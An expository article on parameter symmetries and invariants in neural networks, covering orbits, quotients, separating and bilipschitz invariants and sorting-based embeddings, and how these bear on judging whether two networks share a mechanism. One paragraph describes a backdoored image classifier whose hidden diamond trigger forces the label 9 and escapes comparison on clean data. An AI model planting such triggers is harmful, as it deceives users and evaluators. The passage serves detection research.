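# Which parameter invariants separate different neural network mechanisms

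## Weights, functions, symmetries and mechanisms

A neural network is a function that depends on its weights, a long list of numbers set by training. Many different lists of weights give exactly the same function, because the order in which a network stores its internal units doesn't affect its output, and because a large weight in one place can make up for a small one in another. A parameter invariant is a quantity computed from the weights that stays the same under such changes.

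Invariants matter mainly to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what trained networks do by studying their internals. Researchers in this field want to establish that two networks solve a task in the same way, or that one network contains five separate mechanisms. Raw weights are unreliable evidence for either claim, as a network with just two hidden neurons can show.

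### A network small enough to write out

Take a network with two input numbers, one layer of two hidden neurons, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its two incoming weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's outgoing weight and adds up:

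f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂·x)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the pairs of incoming weights, and a₁ and a₂ are the outgoing weights. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, inside each neuron, but it changes nothing essential here. There are six weights in total, so every setting of them is a point in a six-dimensional space. The weights of a large language model are likewise a point in a space with billions of dimensions.

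Suppose the first neuron has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 4, and the second has (3, −1) and 5. The point in parameter space is (1, 2, 4, 3, −1, 5). On the input (1, 1), the first neuron computes 3 and contributes 12, and the second computes 2 and contributes 10, so the output is 22.

Swapping the two neurons moves the point to (3, −1, 5, 1, 2, 4). The cosine similarity between the old and new lists, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction, is only 0.75. The output is still 22, and it stays the same for every other input too, because the swap only changes the order of two terms in a sum.

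We can also leave the neurons in place, double the first one's incoming weights to (2, 4), and halve its outgoing weight to 2. The neuron now computes 6 but still contributes 12. Its contribution stays the same on every input because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), and the same is true for any other positive factor. A negative factor fails because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

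### Groups, orbits, invariants, quotients and fibres

Swaps and rescalings are parameter symmetries, and together they form a group. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define a group as a set with an associative rule for combining its members, in which one member does nothing and every member has an inverse. In the example, a member of the group consists of two positive numbers, one for each neuron, and a choice of whether to swap. Halving undoes doubling, and a second swap undoes the first. Order can matter, because doubling the first neuron and then swapping puts the doubled neuron in second place, while swapping before doubling the first neuron doubles the other one.

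A group action specifies what each element g of the group does to each point θ. The identity element must leave every point unchanged, and applying g′ and then g must give the same result as applying their product gg′. It is useful to distinguish a group from its action because the same group can act on different things. For example, the group of permutations of h objects can act on h hidden neurons or on the h attention heads of a transformer.

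The orbit of a point is the set of all points the group can map it to. In the example, the orbit contains (c, 2c, 4/c, 3d, −d, 5/d) for all positive c and d, together with the swapped version of each. These points form two separate two-dimensional curved surfaces in six-dimensional space. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that, for networks of this kind, swapping is discrete, so only rescaling lets the weights move continuously along an orbit.

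An invariant is a function of the weights that is constant on each orbit. In the example, a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = (4, 8) + (15, −5) = (19, 3) is an invariant. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's w by some factor and divides its a by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged, and swapping the neurons only reorders the sum. Whether a function is invariant depends on the group. The sum of the squares of all six weights stays at 56 after a swap, but doubling w₁ and halving a₁ changes it to 59, so it is invariant under the group of swaps but not under a group that also includes rescaling.

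Collapsing each orbit to a single point gives the quotient. Each orbit here is two-dimensional and the parameter space has six dimensions, so the quotient has four. An invariant assigns one value to each orbit, so it is equivalent to a function on the quotient.

The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it on every input. A symmetry leaves the function unchanged, so the fibre contains the whole orbit. For the example point, the fibre and the orbit are the same set. This follows from a proof, cited by Zhao and colleagues, that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no symmetries beyond permutation and positive rescaling, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on and off along the same line. When every fibre is a single orbit, the weights are identifiable up to the group.

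Sometimes the fibre is larger than the set of parameters that rescaling can reach. For example, a single neuron ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x both when (a, b) is (0, 0) and when it is (0, −1), but these two settings are related by a hidden symmetry because no rescaling turns one into the other.

Which group to use depends on the architecture. The table below restates Zhao and colleagues' list of symmetries for common components and adds the attention head from their discussion of transformers. W₁ stands for a layer's incoming weights, W₂ for its outgoing weights, and g for a member of the group.

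| Component | Group | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers | Invertible matrices | W₁ becomes gW₁, W₂ becomes W₂g⁻¹ |
| Homogeneous activation, such as ReLU | Positive rescalings, one per neuron | Incoming weights grow by a factor, outgoing weights shrink to match |
| Tanh activation | Sign flips, one per neuron | Incoming and outgoing weights both change sign |
| Radial activation, which rescales the hidden vector according to its length | Rotations and reflections | W₁ becomes gW₁, W₂ becomes W₂g⁻¹ |
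| Batch normalisation, which standardises each feature across a batch of inputs | Positive rescalings | W becomes gW, with no compensating change elsewhere |
| Softmax, which turns scores into proportions | Translations | Every row of W gains the same vector |
| Any activation that treats all neurons alike | Permutations | Neurons change places, taking their weights along |
| Radial basis function network | Permutations | Units change places with their centres, widths and weights |
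| Attention head | Invertible matrices | Query weights become W_Q g⁻¹, key weights become W_K gᵀ |

A large network inherits the symmetries of all its parts, so these entries combine. Nobody knows whether such lists are complete in general. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) presents a machine-learning method for finding symmetries and describes their existence and number as open questions.

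### The ladder of sameness

Two networks of the same architecture can be the same in at least four senses, from strict to loose:

1. They have the same weights.
2. Their weights lie in the same orbit.
3. They compute the same function on all inputs.
4. They give the same outputs on some dataset.

Each implies the next, but the converses fail. The swapped network has different weights from the original but is in the same orbit. The neurons with weights (0, 0) and (0, −1) compute the same function but are in different orbits. Two networks can also compute different functions but give the same outputs on a dataset. If x₁ + 2x₂ is negative for every input in the dataset, the first neuron of the example always outputs zero there, so changing its outgoing weight from 4 to 400 would not change any output on the dataset.

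That last gap is wide in trained networks. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) study what they call the empirical fibre, the set of all weight settings that give the same outputs on a particular dataset. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Then they counted the independent directions in which one layer's weights could move without changing the outputs on 10,000 of the training images, holding the slope of every activation function fixed. In the second and third hidden layers, between 16% and 64% of a layer's dimensions were free. The main reason, as in the toy case, was that a ReLU neuron's incoming weights matter only on the inputs that switch it on. Permutation and rescaling explain none of this freedom, because they preserve the outputs on all inputs, while moving along these free directions could change the output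 on a new image.

Zhao and colleagues describe another loosening, which falls outside the ladder. A transformation may change a network's outputs but preserve its training loss, the score that training is meant to reduce. For example, if the loss depends only on inner products between outputs, rotating all the outputs together doesn't change the loss. Two networks with equal loss may therefore produce different outputs on every input.

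### What researchers mean by a mechanism

Mechanisms do not appear in any of the four rungs, and researchers use the word "mechanism" loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, uses it for the organisation of a network's internal values, or of the operations on them, that produces a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists candidates for what counts as a mechanism, including neurons, learned features, circuits, patterns across populations of neurons and dynamics over time, and advises researchers to treat the choice between them as a hypothesis to test.

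"Mechanism" often means a circuit, which is a part of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, and its edges are the flow of information between them. The best-known example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that together let a language model pick up patterns from its prompt.

Other researchers use "mechanism" to mean an algorithm, a procedure that can be written down without reference to any particular network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. Some networks placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles, which requires multiplying one input by the other. Others averaged the two positions and determined which slice of the disc the midpoint fell in, which can be done with an absolute value instead.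 Small changes in architecture or starting weights could determine which procedure a network learned, even though the task was the same.

A third usage locates mechanisms in the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's weight vector as a sum of simpler vectors and look for a sum in which the network needs only a few of the terms to process any one input. Each term is a candidate mechanism and may span many neurons and several layers. The method at first handled only toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used a successor method on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They point out that the weights form a single vector with no obvious division into parts, so the division depends on the criteria researchers impose.

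All three usages require a way to identify a mechanism and to recognise it when it appears again. A researcher who extracts a part from a network has to check that it still performs the computation it performed inside the network. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) therefore say that taking models apart requires first verifying that two parts implement the same computation.

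Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that if a small model and a large one share a mechanism, it is enough to interpret the small one. They tested this on a task in which a model must work out who received a drink, and judged a model with 160 million weights equivalent to one with 2.8 billion from the same family. It is uncertain how far interpretations transfer between models. Barez and colleagues find more evidence that separate models converge on similar algorithms than that they converge on the same internal representations.

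Counting mechanisms is harder, because the count depends on how finely one describes them. The slice-finding networks of Zhong and colleagues ran several imperfect copies of their procedure in parallel, on different circles. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles together gave 91.4%. One could call that three mechanisms or one mechanism with built-in error correction. Described more abstractly, even the angle-adding and slice-finding procedures could count as one mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders.

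### Two kinds of error

A researcher who relies on an invariant to decide whether two mechanisms are the same can go wrong in two ways.

One error is to count a single mechanism as two. The sum of squared weights does this in the example. Someone who accounted for swapping but overlooked rescaling would compare 56 with 59 and report two different networks. Comparing the weights directly is worse, since it treats even the swapped pair as different. Even an invariant that respects every standard symmetry can separate networks with the same function, because a hidden symmetry can put two orbits inside one fibre and the invariant may differ between them. Whether that is an error depends on whether networks with equal functions must share a mechanism, which researchers dispute. Where it is an error, it inflates every count of mechanisms and makes findings look less transferable than they are.

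The opposite error is to treat two different mechanisms as the same. Reversing the sign of all three of the first neuron's weights in the example network changes (1, 2) and 4 to (−1, −2) and −4. The invariant a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ is still (19, 3) because the two minus signs cancel, but the function has changed. On the input (1, 1), the first neuron now outputs zero, and the network returns 10 instead of 22. In the extreme case, a quantity that equals 7 for every network is an invariant, but it doesn't distinguish any networks. A set of invariants is called separating if, for any two different orbits, at least one invariant in the set has different values on them. Proving that a set is separating usually takes far more work than checking that its members are invariant.

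Comparing outputs on a dataset carries the same risk, which directly affects safety. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to read house numbers, then continued the training with some images that carried a small black diamond and were labeled 9, whatever digit they showed. The network learned to classify images with the diamond as 9. This rule never operates on images without the diamond, so comparing outputs on clean images doesn't distinguish the altered network from the original.

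## When invariants separate every orbit

If a set of invariants separates every orbit, two weight settings lie in the same orbit exactly when every invariant in the set has the same value for both. Whether polynomials in the weights can separate every orbit depends mainly on the symmetry group. They can for permutations, sign flips and rotations, but not for rescalings and general changes of basis, because some orbits of these groups come arbitrarily close to other orbits.

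### Separating, generating and generically separating sets

When a group acts by swapping two numbers a and b, the sum a + b and the product ab are invariants. Together they separate all orbits, because a and b are the two solutions of z² − (a + b)z + ab = 0. They also form a generating set, meaning that every polynomial invariant is a polynomial in them. For example, a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab.

Every generating set separates as many orbits as all the polynomial invariants together, but a much smaller set can often do the same. In an example from *Invariant Theory* (Kemper, 2024), a group multiplies two complex numbers x and y by the same nth root of unity (a number whose nth power is 1). The smallest generating set consists of the n + 1 products xⁿ, xⁿ⁻¹y, and so on up to yⁿ. But xⁿ, xⁿ⁻¹y and yⁿ are enough to separate all orbits, so for n = 100, three invariants separate the same orbits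 as 101. The other products can be computed from these three by division, which isn't allowed when building invariants from a generating set.

The smaller set loses no information. *Low Dimensional Invariant Embeddings for Universal Geometric Learning* (Dym and Gortler, 2023) proves that if a set of continuous invariants separates every orbit, then on any closed and bounded set of points, every other continuous invariant is a continuous function of them.

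A generically separating set of invariants may fail on an exceptional set of lower dimension. Dym and Gortler give the example of a weighted graph, in which each pair of nodes has a connection of some strength and the group renumbers the nodes. They compute a sorted list of the strengths of all connections and a sorted list of the total strength at each node. For almost all graphs, the two lists determine the graph up to renumbering. But they don't distinguish, for example, a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles if every connection has strength 1, because both graphs have six connections and a total strength of 2 at every node.

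Definitions of generic separation differ in which points they compare. Dym and Gortler require the invariants to distinguish each point outside the exceptional set from every point in a different orbit, including exceptional points. Blum-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Galois theorem for machine learning*, require this only between points outside the exceptional set. Under either definition, generic separation can be weak evidence about trained networks. Weights drawn at random avoid the exceptional set with probability 1, but training could push weights into it, for example by making two neurons identical.

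### Why polynomials suffice for compact groups

A group of matrices is compact if the entries of its members stay within fixed bounds and every limit of members is also a member. All finite groups and the group of rotations are compact. The group of positive rescalings is not, because the factors can grow without limit.

Let A and B be two different orbits of a compact group that acts linearly. Three steps produce a polynomial invariant that separates them:

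1. Both orbits are closed and bounded, and they have no point in common, so there is a gap between them. Some continuous function therefore equals 0 on all of A and 1 on all of B.
2. By the Weierstrass approximation theorem, some polynomial p stays within 1/4 of that function on both orbits. So p is at most 1/4 on A and at least 3/4 on B.
3. Replace p(x) by the average of p(gx) over all members g of the group. Since gx never leaves the orbit of x, the average is still at most 1/4 on A and at least 3/4 on B. It is invariant, and it is still a polynomial, because a linear change of variables doesn't raise the degree.

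For an infinite compact group, the average in step 3 is an integral over a uniform distribution on the group. For example, averaging x² over all rotations of the plane gives (x² + y²)/2, which equals 1/2 on the circle of radius 1 and 2 on the circle of radius 2. Any set of generators therefore separates the orbits of a compact group, as Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues (2025) note in *If you can distinguish, you can express*.

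For finite groups Kemper has a more explicit construction. In the case of two numbers a and b that may change places, it multiplies out

(z − a − bt)(z − b − at)

where z and t are auxiliary variables. The coefficients contain a + b, ab and a² + b². A polynomial of this kind splits into its factors in only one way, so two pairs with the same coefficients must have the same factors and can differ only by a swap. The construction works for any finite group, with one factor for each member of the group, but it quickly becomes impractical. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 permutations, and hence as many factors.

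### Two ways to fail

Now let every positive number t move the point (x, y) to (tx, ty). If p is an invariant polynomial, then p(tx, ty) = p(x, y) for every t. As t shrinks towards zero, the left side approaches p(0, 0), so p(x, y) = p(0, 0) at every point, and p is constant. The orbits are the origin and the infinitely many rays that leave it, and no polynomial invariant distinguishes any two of them. The argument uses only continuity, so every continuous invariant is also constant. The proof for compact groups fails here because the rays come arbitrarily close to each other near the origin, and because no uniform distribution exists on all positive numbers.

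In algebra, "separating" often has a weaker meaning. *Separating Invariants and Finite Reflection Groups* (Dufresne, 2008) follows the convention that a separating set need only distinguish the orbits that some polynomial invariant distinguishes. By that convention, the constant 1 is a separating set for scaling the plane. A theorem about separating sets in this sense does not by itself imply that two networks with equal invariants lie in the same orbit.

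Rescaling a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight x and one outgoing weight y moves (x, y) to (tx, y/t). This multiplies the product xᵃyᵇ by tᵃ⁻ᵇ, which equals 1 for all t only if a = b. Every polynomial invariant is therefore a polynomial in xy.

The invariant xy fails to separate orbits in two cases. It equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on different orbits because a positive t cannot change a sign. These two weight settings also compute different functions, as in the sign-reversal example of the previous section. The invariant also equals 0 on five different orbits: the origin and the four half-axes.

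These failures have different causes. Each half-axis comes arbitrarily close to the origin, so every continuous invariant has the same value on all five orbits. The orbits of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are the two branches of a hyperbola, which are about 2.8 apart at their closest. A continuous invariant can separate them, but no polynomial invariant can.

### The theorem on orbit closures

The closure of an orbit consists of the orbit and all the points it approaches. A continuous invariant is constant on the closure, so it cannot separate two orbits whose closures meet. For reductive groups over the complex numbers, all polynomial invariants agree on two points exactly when the closures of their orbits meet. Kemper states this theorem, as does *Polynomial Bounds for Invariant Functions Separating Orbits* (Kadish, 2010).

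Reductive groups include all finite groups, the nonzero complex numbers under multiplication, and the invertible complex matrices of a given size. Over the complex numbers, each of these groups has a linear operation that replaces averaging: it turns any polynomial into an invariant one and leaves invariant polynomials unchanged. For the action (tx, y/t) with t complex and nonzero, averaging over the values of t with absolute value 1 is enough. These values form a circle, which is a compact group. The action multiplies xᵃyᵇ by tᵃ⁻ᵇ, whose average over the circle is zero unless a = b. Only powers of xy therefore remain, and these are invariant under every nonzero t.

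When t is complex, the theorem describes the example exactly. Each nonzero value of xy corresponds to a single closed orbit. The value 0 corresponds to three orbits, which are the origin and each of the two axes with the origin removed. The closures of all three contain the origin.

Over the real numbers, two orbits with disjoint closures may not be separated by any invariant polynomial. For example, t = −1 takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1), but it isn't in the group of positive numbers, so the points lie in different orbits. A polynomial that is invariant for all positive t is also invariant for all nonzero complex t, so it must take the same value at both points. Allowing negative t merges these two orbits but doesn't solve the general problem. If each nonzero real t instead takes (x, y) to (t²x, y/t²), the points are still in different orbits, because only t = ±i would take (1, 1) to (−1, −1).

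Separation for a complex group doesn't always imply separation for the real groups inside it, since one complex orbit can contain several real ones. Dym and Gortler write that it does, but their results don't depend on this claim because they prove each of their real cases directly with linear algebra. They also show that every full-rank matrix has a closed orbit under closed, non-compact groups of d × d matrices that multiply a d × n matrix from the left, where n is at least d. Problems like the half-axis one then arise only among matrices of lower rank.

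Restricting to real numbers can also help. The polynomial x² + y² separates all orbits of real points under rotation, because only the origin gives 0. Over the complex numbers, it is also 0 at (1, i), so it does not separate that point from the origin.

### Signs, ratios and case distinctions

For the action (tx, y/t) with positive t, adding the signs of x and y to the product xy fixes both failures. The signs distinguish (1, 1) from (−1, −1), and the origin and the four half-axes from each other. However, the sign of x is discontinuous at zero, so an arbitrarily small change in the weight can change it.

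A piecewise polynomial avoids the jump but separates fewer orbits. Under the same action, x|y| and |x|y are continuous invariants. Both equal 1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (−1, −1), so they separate the orbits of those points, but both are 0 on all five orbits where xy = 0. No continuous invariant can separate any of those five orbits from each other.

Ratios can help when the only polynomials invariant under scaling are constants. Dividing a nonzero vector by its length gives an invariant of positive scaling that separates all rays, but it is undefined at the origin. By Rosenlicht's theorem, which Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues discuss, invariant ratios of polynomials separate generic orbits over the complex numbers for any group defined by polynomial equations. This can fail for real weights. For the action (t²x, y/t²), every invariant ratio depends only on xy, so it has the same value at (x,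 y) and (−x, −y) wherever it is defined. Away from the axes, these points lie in different real orbits, so separation fails even for generic orbits.

Kadish allows case distinctions by adding one operation to ordinary arithmetic, a "quasi-inverse" that returns 1/f when f is nonzero and 0 when f is zero. Multiplying x by its quasi-inverse gives 1 if x is nonzero and 0 otherwise, so a formula can test whether a weight is zero. If the plane is scaled by all nonzero t, three invariants separate every orbit: this test for x, the same test for y, and y times the quasi-inverse of x. When x is nonzero, the third is the slope of the line through the origin and the point (x, y).

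Kadish proved that finitely many functions of this kind separate all orbits of any algebraic group, reductive or not, that acts linearly over an algebraically closed field such as the complex numbers. The invariants come from the polynomial equations that define an orbit's closure. Gaussian elimination puts these equations into a standard form, whose coefficients are the invariants, and the quasi-inverse handles the steps where elimination would otherwise have to test whether an entry is zero. These invariants separate orbits even when their closures meet, because two different orbits never have the same closure.

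### How many invariants are enough

The usual counts are 2D + 1 invariants for full separation and D + 1 for generic separation, where D is a dimension. A loop of string, which has D = 1, shows where these counts come from. Its shadow on a wall usually crosses itself at a few points, so two coordinates identify almost every point of the string. Three coordinates identify them all, and a loop in a higher-dimensional space can be moved into three dimensions without creating a crossing.

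N separating invariants map each orbit to its own point in N-dimensional space, and these points form a D-dimensional shape. Projecting the shape along a direction merges two points only if the line between them runs in that direction. The set of pairs of points has dimension 2D, and each pair determines one direction, so the directions that merge points form a set of dimension at most 2D. The set of all directions has dimension N − 1. If N is greater than 2D + 1, some direction therefore merges no points, and projecting along it reduces the number of invariants by one while keeping all orbits separate.

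What D stands for varies between sources:

- Dufresne and Jeffries (2013), in *Separating Invariants and Local Cohomology*, consider finite groups and take D to be the dimension of the space on which the group acts. They credit the 2D + 1 bound to an argument in Dufresne's earlier work.
- Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues state Dufresne's bound for compact groups, with D the dimension of the quotient. They use the same D for the generic count of D + 1.
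- Kemper's version covers every group, with D the largest number of polynomial invariants that satisfy no polynomial equation among themselves. The resulting 2D + 1 invariants separate only what polynomials can.
- Dym and Gortler take D to be the dimension of the set of points that one wants to compare, for both counts. The set must contain whole orbits, and polynomial equations and inequalities must define it.

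The network from the previous section, with two ReLU neurons and six weights, has a four-dimensional quotient under swaps and rescalings. Kemper's bound gives 9 polynomial invariants, though these cannot detect the sign errors described above. Dym and Gortler's count for the whole six-dimensional space is 13, provided that a suitable family of invariants exists. Their D can also be much smaller than the number of weights, so if the networks of interest formed a ten-dimensional set, 21 invariants would be enough, however many weights each network had.

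Projection requires computing all N original invariants first. Dym and Gortler avoid this by drawing invariants at random from a family p(x, w), in which each choice of the parameters w gives an invariant of x. The family must be strongly separating, meaning that for any two points x and y in different orbits, the choices of w with p(x, w) = p(y, w) form a set of lower dimension than the space of all w. For example, if the group reverses the sign of a whole vector x, the family (w·x)² qualifies because it fails to separate x from y only when w is perpendicular to x − y or to x + y.

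The proof is a dimension count. Suppose w has k parameters and we draw m of them. A failure consists of two points in different orbits and m choices of w that all fail to separate them. The two points contribute at most 2D dimensions and each w contributes at most k − 1, so the set of failures has dimension at most 2D + m(k − 1). With m = 2D + 1 this is mk − 1, one less than the dimension of the space of all draws, so almost every draw separates all orbits. With m = D + 1 the bound is mk + D − 1, so almost every draw fails only for points x in a set of dimension at most D − 1, which is generic separation.

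Dym and Gortler found strongly separating families for several groups, including permutations, where they use sorting. The table lists their families for groups that multiply a d × n matrix X from the left, with n at least d. In the table, w is a random vector and W is a random n × d matrix.

| Group | Random invariant | Where it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | ‖Xw‖² | All matrices |
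| Rotations only | ‖Xw‖² + det(XW) | All matrices |
| Matrices of determinant 1 | det(XW) | Full-rank matrices |
| All invertible matrices | det(XW)² / det(XXᵀ) | Full-rank matrices |

A separating set can be much smaller than a generating set. For an unordered cloud of 1,024 points in three dimensions, the standard generating set has more than 180 million invariants. Here D is 3,072, so 2D + 1 = 6,145 random invariants are enough to separate the orbits.

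These counts are upper bounds, and the true minimum depends on the group. Consider two neurons with three weights each and a group that only swaps them. The general bound for D = 6 is 13. Dufresne and Jeffries show that D + r − 1 polynomials can separate all orbits over the complex numbers only if the group is generated by elements that each fix every point of a subspace of dimension at least D − r. The swap fixes only the three-dimensional subspace where the neurons are equal, so r must be at least 3 and the minimum is at least 8. For real weights, 8 are enough. Three are the entries of the sum of the two weight vectors. The other five are the squares of the dot products of the vectors' difference with five random vectors. These squares determine the difference up to sign, which is all that the swap changes in it.

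Even a small number of invariants can be slow to compute. For weighted graphs, Dym and Gortler's separating invariants multiply together one factor for every renumbering of the nodes, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for full separation. The two sorted lists are quick to compute but only generically separating. When invariants are chosen at random, the theorem guarantees that almost every draw works but doesn't identify a particular one that does. Because computers store numbers with finitely many digits, the exceptions could in principle include every draw a computer can represent. For some of their polynomial families, Dym and Gortler outline a proof that a modest number of bits makes failure unlikely.

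### Stability under small errors

In practice, two lists of invariants are rarely exactly equal, because of rounding and because no two training runs end at the same weights. A researcher has to judge whether the lists are close enough, and separation alone doesn't justify that judgement.

Suppose the group reverses the sign of a single weight w. The invariant w² separates all orbits. But the weights 0 and 0.001 have squares that differ by only 0.000001, while 1,000 and 1,001 have squares that differ by 2,001. The absolute value |w| also separates all orbits, and its values on two orbits differ by exactly the distance between them.

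Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023), in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, make this precise for groups that preserve distances, such as permutations and rotations. They define the distance d between two orbits as the smallest distance between a point of one and a point of the other. A list of invariants f is bilipschitz if there are positive constants α and β such that, for all x and y,

α d ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ β d

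The lower bound means that close values imply close orbits, and the upper bound means that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the values. The distortion is the ratio of the best β to the best α. It is 1 for |w|, but it is undefined for w² because neither constant exists.

Wilkinson's polynomial, (z − 1)(z − 2)⋯(z − 20), is their most striking example of instability. The coefficients of such a polynomial are invariant when its twenty roots are reordered, and they separate all orbits. Yet changing the coefficient of z¹⁹ by an amount as small as a computer's rounding error moves several roots substantially.

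Choosing better polynomials cannot remove the problem entirely, because polynomial invariants of a nontrivial finite linear group are never bilipschitz on the whole space. Cahill, Iverson and Mixon proved that, for a finite group, no bilipschitz invariant is differentiable at a point fixed by a group element other than the identity. Every linear group fixes the origin, and polynomials are differentiable there. For a single weight w, if f is differentiable and f(w) = f(−w), the slope of f at zero must be zero, so f barely changes when w is small.

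The same loss of sensitivity occurs wherever two neurons are equal, because swapping them changes nothing. For two neurons with one weight each, moving the weights from (1, 1) to (1.001, 0.999) leaves their sum at 2 and changes their product only from 1 to 0.999999. The distance between the orbits is about 0.0014, more than a thousand times the change in the invariants.

Some polynomial invariants become stable after a simple correction. If the group reverses the sign of a whole vector x, the matrix xxᵀ separates all orbits but is unstable in the same way as w². Dividing it by the length of x gives a distortion of √2, the smallest that any list of invariants can achieve when x has at least two entries. For rotations and reflections of a matrix X, taking the matrix square root of XᵀX has a similar effect. Nobody has found a general way to make such corrections, according to *Estimating the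 Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (2025).

Max filters are a more general alternative. A max filter compares x with a fixed vector y, the template, by taking the largest inner product between x and any vector in the orbit of y. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (Cahill, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a finite group that preserves distances in a D-dimensional space, 2D randomly chosen templates almost always give a bilipschitz list, but the distortion can be large. For sign reversal, the distortion of max filters cannot go below about 1.66. For some reflection groups, it grows in proportion to D, although a distortion of 1 is possible for those groups. The same paper proves that applying a suitable linear map to the max filters brings the distortion arbitrarily close to the optimum for sign reversal, finite groups of rotations of the plane, and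 finite reflection groups. Whether this works for all closed groups that preserve distances is an open question.

Rescaling falls outside this theory because it doesn't preserve distances. Under the action (tx, y/t), the orbit where xy = 1 contains (100, 0.01) and the orbit where xy = 2 contains (100, 0.02). These points are 0.01 apart, and applying the action with a larger t moves them closer together. If t can be any nonzero real number, any two orbits are at distance zero, as Cahill, Iverson and Mixon point out. The invariant xy differs by 1 between these two orbits, so no finite β can satisfy the definition. A stability guarantee for rescaled neurons therefore requires a different measure of distance between weight settings.

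## Reordering neurons

In a network with one hidden layer, we can write each hidden neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights as one vector. With 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, each vector has 784 + 1 + 10 = 795 entries. Reordering the neurons only changes the order of these vectors. If we ignore their order, the layer is a collection of n vectors with d entries each.

Permutations form a finite group, so invariant polynomials can separate all orbits. The practical problem is finding invariants that a computer can evaluate for a layer of realistic size. Networks with several hidden layers add a second problem, because reordering the neurons in either of two neighbouring hidden layers rearranges the weight matrix between them.

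### Why sorting each weight separately fails

If each neuron were a single number, sorting would be enough, because two lists are reorderings of each other exactly when their sorted versions are equal. For neurons that are vectors, sorting each coordinate separately across neurons gives an invariant that doesn't separate orbits.

Suppose each neuron has one incoming weight, one outgoing weight and no bias. Layer A consists of the neurons (1, 3) and (2, 4), and layer B of (1, 4) and (2, 3). In both layers the sorted incoming weights are 1 and 2, and the sorted outgoing weights are 3 and 4. No reordering turns A into B, but sorting the weights separately can't distinguish them because it discards which incoming weight belongs to which outgoing weight. The layers also compute different functions. With ReLU neurons and an input of 1, A outputs 1·3 + 2·4 = 11 and B outputs 1·4 + 2·3 = 10.

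### Power sums and sorted projections

The sum of products that distinguishes A from B is a mixed power sum. We compute one by choosing an exponent for each entry, raising the entries of every neuron to these powers, multiplying the results within each neuron, and adding the products over all neurons. The mixed power sums of total degree at most n generate all polynomial invariants, as Dym and Gortler note, so they separate all orbits. But the layer of 128 neurons has about 10¹⁶⁰ of them.

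Sorting becomes useful again if we first combine the entries of each neuron into one number. We choose a vector v, called the direction, replace each neuron x with its projection v·x, and sort the n projections. For v = (1, 1), layer A gives 4 and 6, while layer B gives 5 and 5.

One direction is rarely enough to separate all orbits. *Quantitative Bounds for Sorting-Based Permutation-Invariant Embeddings* (Dym, Wellershoff and colleagues, 2025) proves that n(d − 1) + 1 directions are enough if any d of them are linearly independent. Suppose two different collections have the same sorted projections in every chosen direction. After the neurons they share are removed, some neuron x remains in the first collection. In each direction, x has the same projection as some remaining neuron y in the second collection, so the direction is perpendicular to x − y. For each y, the vector x − y is nonzero,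 so at most d − 1 of the directions can be perpendicular to it. The second collection has at most n neurons, so there can be at most n(d − 1) directions, which contradicts the assumption that there are n(d − 1) + 1.

For two neurons with two weights each, the theorem requires three directions. Separate sorting uses only two, the coordinate axes. Layers A and B come from a general construction of different layers that a small set of directions can't distinguish. The construction takes a nonzero vector perpendicular to each of k directions in the plane. One collection contains all sums of an even number of these vectors, and the other contains all sums of an odd number. Adding or removing the vector perpendicular to a given direction pairs each even sum with an odd sum that has the same projection in that direction, so all k sorted lists agree. For the two axes, this gives {(0, 0), (1, 1)}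 and {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, and adding (1, 3) to every neuron produces A and B.

The construction needs 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, so the number of directions it rules out grows only logarithmically with n. The minimum number of directions needed lies between this and the upper bound. For four neurons with two weights each, three directions are never enough, four are enough if chosen well, and any five are enough if no two are parallel.

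Each direction yields n sorted numbers, for a total of 13 million in the layer of 128 neurons. A smaller invariant is the single number u · sort(Xv), where X is the table with one neuron per row and u is a second random vector. For v = (1, 1) and u = (1, 2), layer A gives 4 + 12 = 16 and layer B gives 5 + 10 = 15. With u = (1, 1), both layers give 10, so the invariant doesn't separate them. Dym, Wellershoff and colleagues prove that almost every choice of (2n − 1)d pairs of u and v separates all orbits, which is slightly fewer pairs than the general count in the previous section. For a layer with 101,760 weights, this means 202,725 numbers, and any continuous separating invariants need at least 101,760.

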